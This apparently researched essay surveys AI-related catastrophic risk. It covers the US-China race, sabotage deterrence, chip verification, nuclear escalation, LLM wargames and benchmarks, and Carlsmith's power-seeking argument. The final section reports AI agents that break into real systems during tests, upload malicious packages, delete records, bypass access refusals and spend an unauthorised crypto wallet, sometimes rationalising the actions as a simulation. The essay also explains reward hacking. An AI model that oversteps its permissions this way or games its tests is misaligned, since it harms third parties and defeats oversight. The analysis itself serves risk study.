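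Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but the payoffs they suggest favour restraint less than their conclusion does. In their revised table, a state gets 3 if both sides hold back or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing is therefore never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. However, they put little weight on the exact numbers and rest their case mostly on the claim that a state can influence its rival's choice. Racing gives the rival a reason to race too, and a state that holds back can still bargain, threaten sanctions and offer inspections.

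It also matters whether the rival is racing now. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they blame American companies and officials for much of the race talk. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's chips fit their view, since a government desperate to win within a year or two would probably take every chip it could get. But China could be racing in secret or could decide to start. American companies are also clearly racing one another, and they face the same payoffs. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. If those rules bound every company, none would have to trust the others to slow down.

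### Racing to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the United States should build superintelligence before China because authoritarian rulers could use it to make their power permanent. He also thought a healthy lead would make America safer, because the country could use part of that lead to do extra safety work at the critical moment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

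Using a lead to work on safety is sensible, but the lead has to be long enough. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States is about six and a half months ahead of China. A longer pause would give up that lead, and a theft during the pause could erase it in a day. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to wait while the United States gains the power to dominate it, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a war with losses the United States can bear. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home.

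The one strong argument left for racing applies if a rival will certainly build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, and if a second racer adds little danger. Restraint then means accepting the same risk of catastrophe with less influence over the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do in that case, because they think no rival is certain to race. They are right about today's rivals, but a government might one day have good evidence that its rival will not stop.

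### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. The threat would deter every state from trying. The strategy is attractive because it would need no treaty and little trust. It would also change the payoffs directly, because racing alone is worth little if a rival destroys the project before it succeeds.

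The threat works only if the attacker can find the project and stop it. Sabotage usually delays a programme rather than ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. AI projects may also become harder to sabotage as they use their own models to find and fix security flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A state might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed the final training run was under way there.

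The red line is also unclear, because nobody agrees on when a model is close to superintelligence, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to build such a model, so in time a project might not need a large data centre that an enemy could find. Both sides would have to believe in the doctrine before a crisis. A government that thought superintelligence was a fantasy would see an attack on its computers as ordinary aggression and might retaliate.

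For these reasons, sabotage is more plausible as a way to buy time than as a permanent settlement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it deserves further study because a race might carry just as great a risk of nuclear escalation, but they can't say whether sabotage or a race would be worse.

### Cooperation and how to check it

Rendall and colleagues recommend starting with cooperation that needs little trust. They want Chinese experts to join existing international forums on AI safety. They also want states to share methods for keeping AI under control, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety methods are harder to separate from military capability than those devices were, because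 a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army. A state that thinks it has solved the safety problem may also race harder.

An agreement to limit AI itself would need verification. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that records how the chip is used. These processors could confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed amount of computing without revealing anything else about the model. If someone opened the case, the chip would erase its secret keys and could destroy itself. If states agreed, the processors could also block forbidden training runs. In the stag hunt, verification raises each side's estimate of p, and blocking removes the option of racing alone on those chips.

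Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how rivals might come to trust the devices. Each bloc could supply its own processor, and a chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. Secretly training a frontier model would take far more than 1,000 chips, so cheating on that scale would be risky. But stealing a model from the system might take only one compromised device, and the same sampling would have a 99.9 percent chance of missing it.

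No country has deployed such a system, and millions of AI chips already exist without it. Inspectors would have to register those chips and look for hidden data centres. As algorithms improve, smaller and less closely watched collections of chips will become more dangerous. A verified agreement could still slow a race for several years, longer than any lead the United States has now, and would not depend on China accepting American dominance.

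Petrie and colleagues also suggest a way to make restraint more attractive to the side that is behind. The leader could let a rival run its best model on sealed chips that the rival controls. The rival could use the model privately, without the leader being able to withdraw it, but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. This would reduce the fear of being shut out that drives both racing and preventive war, but any American president would find it hard to persuade Congress to accept the arrangement.

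### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

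The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained such an agreement. Even a written agreement would allow a great deal, including attacks like the strike on the school in Minab, since a human was involved in that decision.

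Neither meeting is known to have limited how fast either country may develop AI, or to have given either a right to inspect the other's data centres. The talks therefore give each side little new evidence about whether the other would hold back. The incident channel could be useful sooner. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face in July, Beijing would need to hear from Washington within hours that nobody there had ordered the attack, and would then have to decide whether to believe it.

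## Nuclear deterrence and accidental escalation

In a crisis, a government that could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once would have a reason to do so, and the rival would have a reason to fire before it lost them. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, removes both reasons. Robert Jervis's argument that nuclear weapons make war between their owners very unlikely depends on this capability. AI could undermine that argument by making hidden weapons easier to find. Even if every arsenal could survive an attack, AI could help start a nuclear war by giving leaders false information or leaving them no time to check it.

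Nuclear war is the clearest route from military AI to a catastrophe. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet bloc and China. Smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight and ruin harvests. By one estimate, even a war with about 100 bombs could cut American and Chinese maize and wheat production by 20 to 40 percent over the first five years and put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Scientists disagree about these climate models, but the direct deaths alone would far exceed Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths for a global catastrophe. Extinction is much less likely. Some analysts expect humanity to survive even if more than 90 percent of people died, though others warn that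 the survivors might never fully recover.

### How AI could expose hidden weapons

Missiles in silos never move, so a rival knows exactly where to aim. Most nuclear powers therefore keep some of their weapons on submarines, and Russia, China and North Korea also carry missiles on large trucks that can hide in tunnels or forests. To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to find nearly all of these at about the same time and destroy them before they can fire.

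A modern missile submarine is barely louder than the sea around it. Seabed microphones, aircraft, satellites and drone boats might each pick up a faint trace of one, mixed with the noise of waves, whales and cargo ships. AI is good at combining weak signals, so it could detect a submarine that no single sensor would reveal. It could also monitor thousands of cheap floating sensors, far more than a navy's staff could watch.

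Finding mobile launchers is the kind of work Maven already does. Radar satellites can photograph the ground at night and through cloud, and software can compare each picture with the last. But a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can move 20 kilometres during a missile's half-hour flight, so the attacker needs to track it continuously. Maas and colleagues also relay an argument that there are too few reliable images of nuclear launchers to train the software. That objection is probably weaker than it was in 2023, because newer models need fewer examples of each object, but camouflage and dummy launchers can still mislead them.

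Better missile defence would matter most after a first strike. A shield that stops 90 percent of warheads would still let through 100 from an attack with 1,000, but only two if a first strike had cut the enemy's arsenal to 20. Two hydrogen bombs could still kill millions of people, but a reckless leader might accept those deaths. AI could improve a shield by telling warheads from decoys, which has always been one of the hardest problems in missile defence.

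An attacker could also target the radars, communication links and command posts that governments need to order a nuclear strike, rather than the weapons themselves. AI that finds software flaws could help attackers break into these systems. Cutting the links would not reliably prevent retaliation, though. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government.

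### The chance of finding ten submarines

Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a probability p of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the attacker finds all ten with probability p¹⁰. For p = 0.9 this is about 0.35, so the attacker would miss at least one submarine about two times in three. For p = 0.99 it is about 0.90. A fairly small improvement in detection can therefore turn a hopeless attack into one that a desperate government might consider. The remaining 10 percent chance of missing at least one submarine is still a huge risk, since a single American submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each.

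The attacker also has to sink the submarines it finds. If it has a 99 percent chance of finding each submarine and a 90 percent chance of sinking each one it finds, its chance of destroying all ten falls back to 0.891¹⁰, or about 32 percent.

These figures can mislead because the searches may not be independent. An attacker might rely on one new method, such as detecting submarine wakes, and that method might work on either the whole fleet or none of it. If it has a 90 percent chance of working, the chance of finding any given submarine is still 90 percent, but the chance of finding all ten rises from 35 percent to 90. A stolen patrol schedule would have a similar effect. Dependence between searches can also help the defender. One fault in the attacker's software or one convincing type of decoy could hide the entire fleet, and the loss of the first submarine would warn the others.

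Small submarine fleets are also more vulnerable than large ones. Britain and France each have four missile submarines and normally keep at least one at sea. When only one is out, an adversary with a 90 percent chance of finding it has the same chance of finding the country's whole force at sea. AI would therefore threaten small arsenals long before it threatened the American one, which has 14 such submarines as well as bombers and hundreds of silos.

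### Countermeasures and fear

The political scientist James Fearon, writing for the American research institute RAND in 2025, argued that countermeasures would remain effective. There are good reasons to agree. The side whose submarines are being hunted can use AI too, for example to design quieter submarines or to steer cheap underwater drones that imitate their sound. The attacker would also have to begin the most complicated military operation in history with software that nobody had tried at full scale against a real enemy, knowing that a single missed submarine could destroy its largest cities.

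Even if Fearon is right, fear of a rival's AI can do damage. Maas and colleagues point out that what a state believes about its rival's capabilities matters as much for deterrence as the capabilities themselves, so AI could destabilise a crisis before anyone had deployed it. Reassuring a rival is difficult because a navy that had learned to track submarines would deny it, and the rival could not tell that denial from an honest one.

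An anxious government therefore has to guess, and the countermeasures it can take quickly are dangerous. It can move its launchers out of their bases during a crisis, which looks like preparation for an attack. It can let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Or it can plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate incoming missiles, so that the attack hits empty silos. These steps would help preserve the ability to retaliate, but they would also raise the risk of retaliation for an attack that never happened.

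### How a nuclear war could start by mistake

Maas and colleagues use a classification by the political scientist James Johnson that separates deliberate escalation from three unintended kinds. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on wrong information. In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two nuclear states against each other, for example by breaking into one state's command system. In accidental escalation, machine faults and human mistakes together cause a launch that nobody properly decided on.

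Short decision times make all three more likely. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes less. After satellites detect the launch and officers assess it, the president may have only a few minutes to decide. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that the United States would not start a war with only five and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered it.

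This kind of judgment would still be necessary even if AI made warning systems more accurate. Suppose a system gives one false alarm every ten years and the true chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. Over 1,000 years there would be about 100 false alarms and one real one, so about 1 percent of alarms would be real. If AI halved the number of false alarms, that share would rise only to about 2 percent.

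If leaders in a crisis believe there is a 5 percent chance of an attack this week, and the chance of a false alarm in the same week is 0.2 percent, they will conclude that an alarm is about 96 percent likely to be real, even if their fear of an attack was mistaken. Rumours that a rival can find submarines could raise that fear, and so make false alarms more dangerous even as better software made them rarer.

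AI could also give leaders more time by analyzing warnings faster, but that time is lost if the armed forces use it to respond sooner. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for human judgment. Kimball also warns that commanders may have to choose from software-generated menus that leave out creative solutions people might think of. Automation bias would make commanders less likely to consider options that are not on the menu.

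Delegating launch decisions to machines saves the most time. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that officials could switch on in a crisis. It would then launch the country's arsenal more or less automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders calmer, because they could be sure of retaliation without firing on an uncertain warning. But false sensor readings combined with a broken communication link could have started a nuclear war.

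In 2023 Maas and colleagues found few states interested in automating launch decisions, although some American commentators had called for an AI version of Dead Hand. They also describe a less obvious form of delegation, in which a human orders an attack but AI chooses the targets and nobody checks them. An order to hit a few military sites could then cause far more destruction than the leader intended.

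A conventional war could become nuclear in a similar way. China uses some of its missile forces for both nuclear and conventional weapons, so American forces using software to rank Chinese launch sites by military value might bomb one that Beijing considers essential to its nuclear deterrent. Kimball warns that AI-planned attacks on nuclear-related sites could provoke nuclear retaliation, and states that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but a government losing a larger war might.

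### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an AI chatbot had helped to produce it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September.

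Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling of CNN's account, in which an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst missed the mistake and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to trusting. The report circulated through the armed forces, and commanders began to plan an operation.

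Officials called the operation off shortly before it was due to start. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026), they had gone back to the original data and found inconsistencies in the identification of the cargo. None of these accounts explains why they rechecked the data. It would be reassuring if the check was routine, but not if it happened because one person had doubts.

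The story relies entirely on anonymous sources. Four people told CNN the military had moved to intercept the ship. Only two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The most alarming remark, that the report "almost started a war", comes from a single source. Israel National News attributes the words "entirely false", used to describe the report, to the same person, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to someone else.

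CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The ship's name and the date are not public, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for the relevant inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

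The claim that an AI-assisted report misled the military is credible, because four people confirmed the preparations and the description of the analyst's work is specific. The claim about war is more doubtful. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but no fighting followed. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been riskier than an agreed inspection, but it would have led to a nuclear exchange only after several more bad decisions.

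The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots. AI let one analyst produce a plausible report quickly. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce and share information faster, and officials said no single set of guidelines covers its use. One source said similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence services. If so, the number of false reports could grow faster than the number of people who check them.

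### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, released in February, Payne (2026) tested how large language models behave when they play the leaders of nuclear states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented superpowers through 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

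On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an action and then privately chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war, which the program described in words without ranking them by number. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that model's side knew it was accidental.

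At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was GPT-5.2 playing against itself. In 76 percent of the games, a model at least threatened a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. After nuclear moves of any kind, including alerts, the other side de-escalated 25 percent of the time.

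No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which they chose 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time.

Full strategic nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because of the accident rule. In one game it chose several tactical strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets, and the program turned them into an all-out attack. This resembles accidental escalation in the real world, because the model had already escalated so far that one accident could start a full nuclear war.

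GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without one, and lost every match against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three quarters of its matches. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. A developer that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have greatly overestimated its caution. Second-strike vulnerability can create a similar deadline for a government that expects to lose its arsenal soon.

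Payne suggests that the models may use nuclear weapons so readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or because they learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical weapons as usable. The game's design may also have encouraged nuclear use. Nuclear strikes killed no real people, and conceding meant losing because every match had a winner. Some instructions also included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again.

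### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., August 2026) points to more restraint. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on them. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model has to recommend one of five options to a nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The other 75 concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers changed the country and added sentences that raised the stakes to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. They gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

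In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which models chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did.

The models often contradicted themselves. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness. A less random setting would probably produce more agreement, but it could also hide from the officer how close the decision had been. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model, gave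 five matching answers on 72 percent of the prompts but recommended nuclear use most often.

The models' choices depended more on which country they advised than on how the prompt was worded. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and suggested a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and for most models the effect was not statistically significant. The gap between countries may reflect real differences in policy rather than bias, since some states, such as Pakistan, threaten to use nuclear weapons early. In answers that the researchers reviewed by hand, the models often based their reasoning on a country's actual policy, such as China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

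### Why the two studies differ

Part of the gap between 95 percent and less than 2 percent arises because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made roughly 31 choices in total. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include it. To reach 95 percent, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 percent. The choices were not independent, because one side's strike often provoked another, but the calculation shows how a small risk in each decision can add up to a large risk over a long crisis.

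The remaining gap probably has more to do with the tests than with the models, since GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its benchmark answers but used tactical weapons in 64 percent of its games. The benchmark scenario ends with the model's answer, so recommending no escalation has no consequences. In the game, the opponent may take territory on the next turn, remember the weakness and win. The benchmark also casts the model as an adviser, while Payne's game casts it as a leader with a reputation to protect.

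As in the game, each side in a real crisis reacts to the other, but real leaders also have allies, secret channels and many ways to compromise. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers, often to combine several options or to attach conditions to one.

Neither study shows what would happen if a government used such a model. No human commander took part, so the results don't show how often officials would follow the advice. Neither study compared the models with human experts in the same scenarios. Earlier research by Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China and found the models more aggressive, but that game had no nuclear options. A military system would also have its own instructions and documents, and newer models may behave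 differently.

Both studies also leave out the kind of error behind the Chinese ship incident. The chatbot there answered a factual question wrongly, and people drew reasonable conclusions from the answer. It did not recommend an attack, and even a model that always advised restraint could cause a crisis in this way.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea and Israel have not. Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it would be awkward for it to promise how it would use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together, which gave the principle some weight between rivals but created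 no way to verify compliance.

Kimball considers the principle necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. A president who read an AI summary of a warning, picked an option from an AI-generated list and ordered a launch within 90 seconds would technically have kept the promise. Even Perimeter had human operators, so Russia could argue that such a system complies. The promises also don't cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces. Humans made every decision to move against the Chinese ship, but the promises don't cover the intelligence that leads to such a confrontation.

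Kimball wants the major powers to turn their statements into a formal and preferably binding commitment, report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and accept independent audits. He also proposes automated "firebreaks" in command systems to stop AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A ban on fully automatic launch is in every government's interest, because a software fault could otherwise start a nuclear war. States are much less likely to accept audits, because none will readily show outsiders its launch software. The political conditions are also poor. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Kimball writes that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since then.

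His proposal to move away from prompt retaliation would help even if nobody could inspect the software. Leaders who are willing to wait until they know an attack is real do not have to trust a warning from a person or a machine. But a government can wait only if it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive, and it will be less confident if it believes AI can find its submarines.

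## The argument that humans could lose control of advanced AI

In the routes to nuclear war described so far, AI misinforms or rushes people, but they still give the orders. A separate argument is that AI systems could one day act against their builders' wishes, and that nobody would be able to stop them. The most detailed version is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and estimated how likely each one was by 2070.

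### Six steps to catastrophe

The argument concerns AI with three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It makes plans and carries them out. It also models the world well enough to predict what it could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith's estimate for each step assumes that the earlier steps have come true:

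| Step | Chance if the earlier steps hold | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
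| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total of about 5 percent is very sensitive to small changes in the probability assigned to each step. If each of the six steps had a 90 percent chance, the total would be 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, so someone could find every step very likely and still think the catastrophe only slightly more probable than not. Carlsmith's low and high estimates for the steps gave totals from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent.

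The first two steps look much more certain now than they did in 2021. Claude found the flaw in HAWK that experts had missed, and companies compete to sell agents that plan and act for hours. It is less clear how well any current model meets the third part of Carlsmith's definition, an accurate understanding of what power would bring. But if we treat steps 1 and 2 as certain and keep the other figures, the overall probability nearly doubles, to 9.9 percent.

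People hesitate to put the probability of any step close to 100 percent, so splitting an argument into more steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to lower the total. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the steps were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. For that reason, Carlsmith treats the total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. But Carlsmith also suspects that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and admits to discussing the subject mostly with people who already worry about it.

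### Misalignment and the usefulness of power

Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned if its designers did not intend it and it results from the system's objectives rather than a lack of skill. A trading program that makes money through a fraud its owners never wanted is misaligned, while one that loses money because it misjudged a share price is only incompetent. Carlsmith compares this to the difference between an employee who steals from the company and one who gives a bad presentation.

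Misalignment can arise because developers can reward results but cannot directly reward motives. If they reward an agent each time its code passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good code or merely to get the tests to pass. Nobody can tell which it has learned until it has a chance to tamper with the tests. Rendall and colleagues argue more generally that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so a system may behave very differently in new conditions.

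Instrumental convergence is the idea that power and survival are useful for almost any goal. Whether a system is trying to cure a disease or win at chess, it will do better with more computers and worse if somebody switches it off. Nick Bostrom also lists keeping one's goals unchanged as a useful aim, because a system that gets new goals will stop working towards the old ones. Carlsmith cites an early OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps because this helped them do so.

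A misaligned system won't necessarily seek power. Carlsmith imagines a program that runs an electricity grid and wrongly cuts off one town during storms. People could die, but the program would threaten humanity as a whole only if it also did something like breaking into other computers to improve its planning or locking out the engineers who tried to override it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the value of extra resources depends on the system's objective and constraints. An agent with ten minutes to answer a question gains nothing from money that would take a year to earn, though such time limits offer less reassurance as developers give agents longer tasks.

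The argument does not require a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a person who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without any malice toward ants.

### The stronger claim of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) go much further than Carlsmith in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that if any company or government builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. They treat disaster as close to certain once somebody builds it, whereas Carlsmith's figure also accounts for the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI by 2070. They also predict extinction, while Carlsmith's fifth step includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

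The two arguments differ mainly at steps 3 and 5. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training almost never produces the goals developers have in mind. They compare it to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar provides energy. People then invented sweeteners that provide none. They also think humanity would get no second attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would win the first contest. Carlsmith warns against assuming that "better than humans" means "capable of anything", and expects people to have other AI systems on their side.

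Soares had already called Carlsmith's 5 percent "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and put the chance above 77 percent. They disagree partly about how to set up the calculation. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for a catastrophe, while Soares prefers to start from the things that must go right for people to survive. If survival takes six separate successes and each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of survival is 53 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent. Soares also expected few useful warnings, because only an AI within a narrow range of ability could do enormous damage and still be weak enough for people to stop.

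Training will plausibly leave any system with goals that differ somewhat from what its makers wanted. But some differences are harmless. A system might flatter its users too much and still shut down when they ask. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires nearly every difference to be fatal in a superintelligence, and nobody can test that on weaker models. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concluded that the evidence made it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. There is much more evidence now, but most of it concerns Carlsmith's third and fourth steps, and little of it concerns the fifth.

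### Can AI remain a tool?

Many people doubt that software can have goals. A company could in principle use language models only to answer questions and leave every action to people. Carlsmith gave this objection some weight. He put the chance that step 2 fails at 20 percent, mainly because collections of specialised tools might do most jobs without any system that plans ahead.

In this argument, though, a "goal" is just an outcome that a system selects actions to reach. A chess program has no desires, but it blocks its opponent's plans because it selects moves that lead to a win. An AI agent that selects actions because they lead to a finished task has a goal in the same sense. The objection has also been a poor forecast of what companies would build. They build agents because a tool that waits for a person to approve every step is slower and less useful.

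A narrower form of the objection still holds. Today's agents mostly pursue tasks that people have given them, and those tasks end. No published incident shows a model keeping a goal of its own for months across unrelated tasks, which disempowering humanity would probably require.

### Break-ins during tests

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Similar incidents at Anthropic came to light within weeks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each time, the model was told to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer as part of a test. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access.

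In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all of this was a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted that explanation but now doubts it. Its researchers re-ran the model from various points in the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real, and it continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed the original evidence, without the history of the task, to other copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic believes the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

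The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real, but it kept going in most of the re-runs. A mistaken internet connection can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

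*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had refused it access. Another paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning raised the question of whether the action was ethical before the model went ahead.

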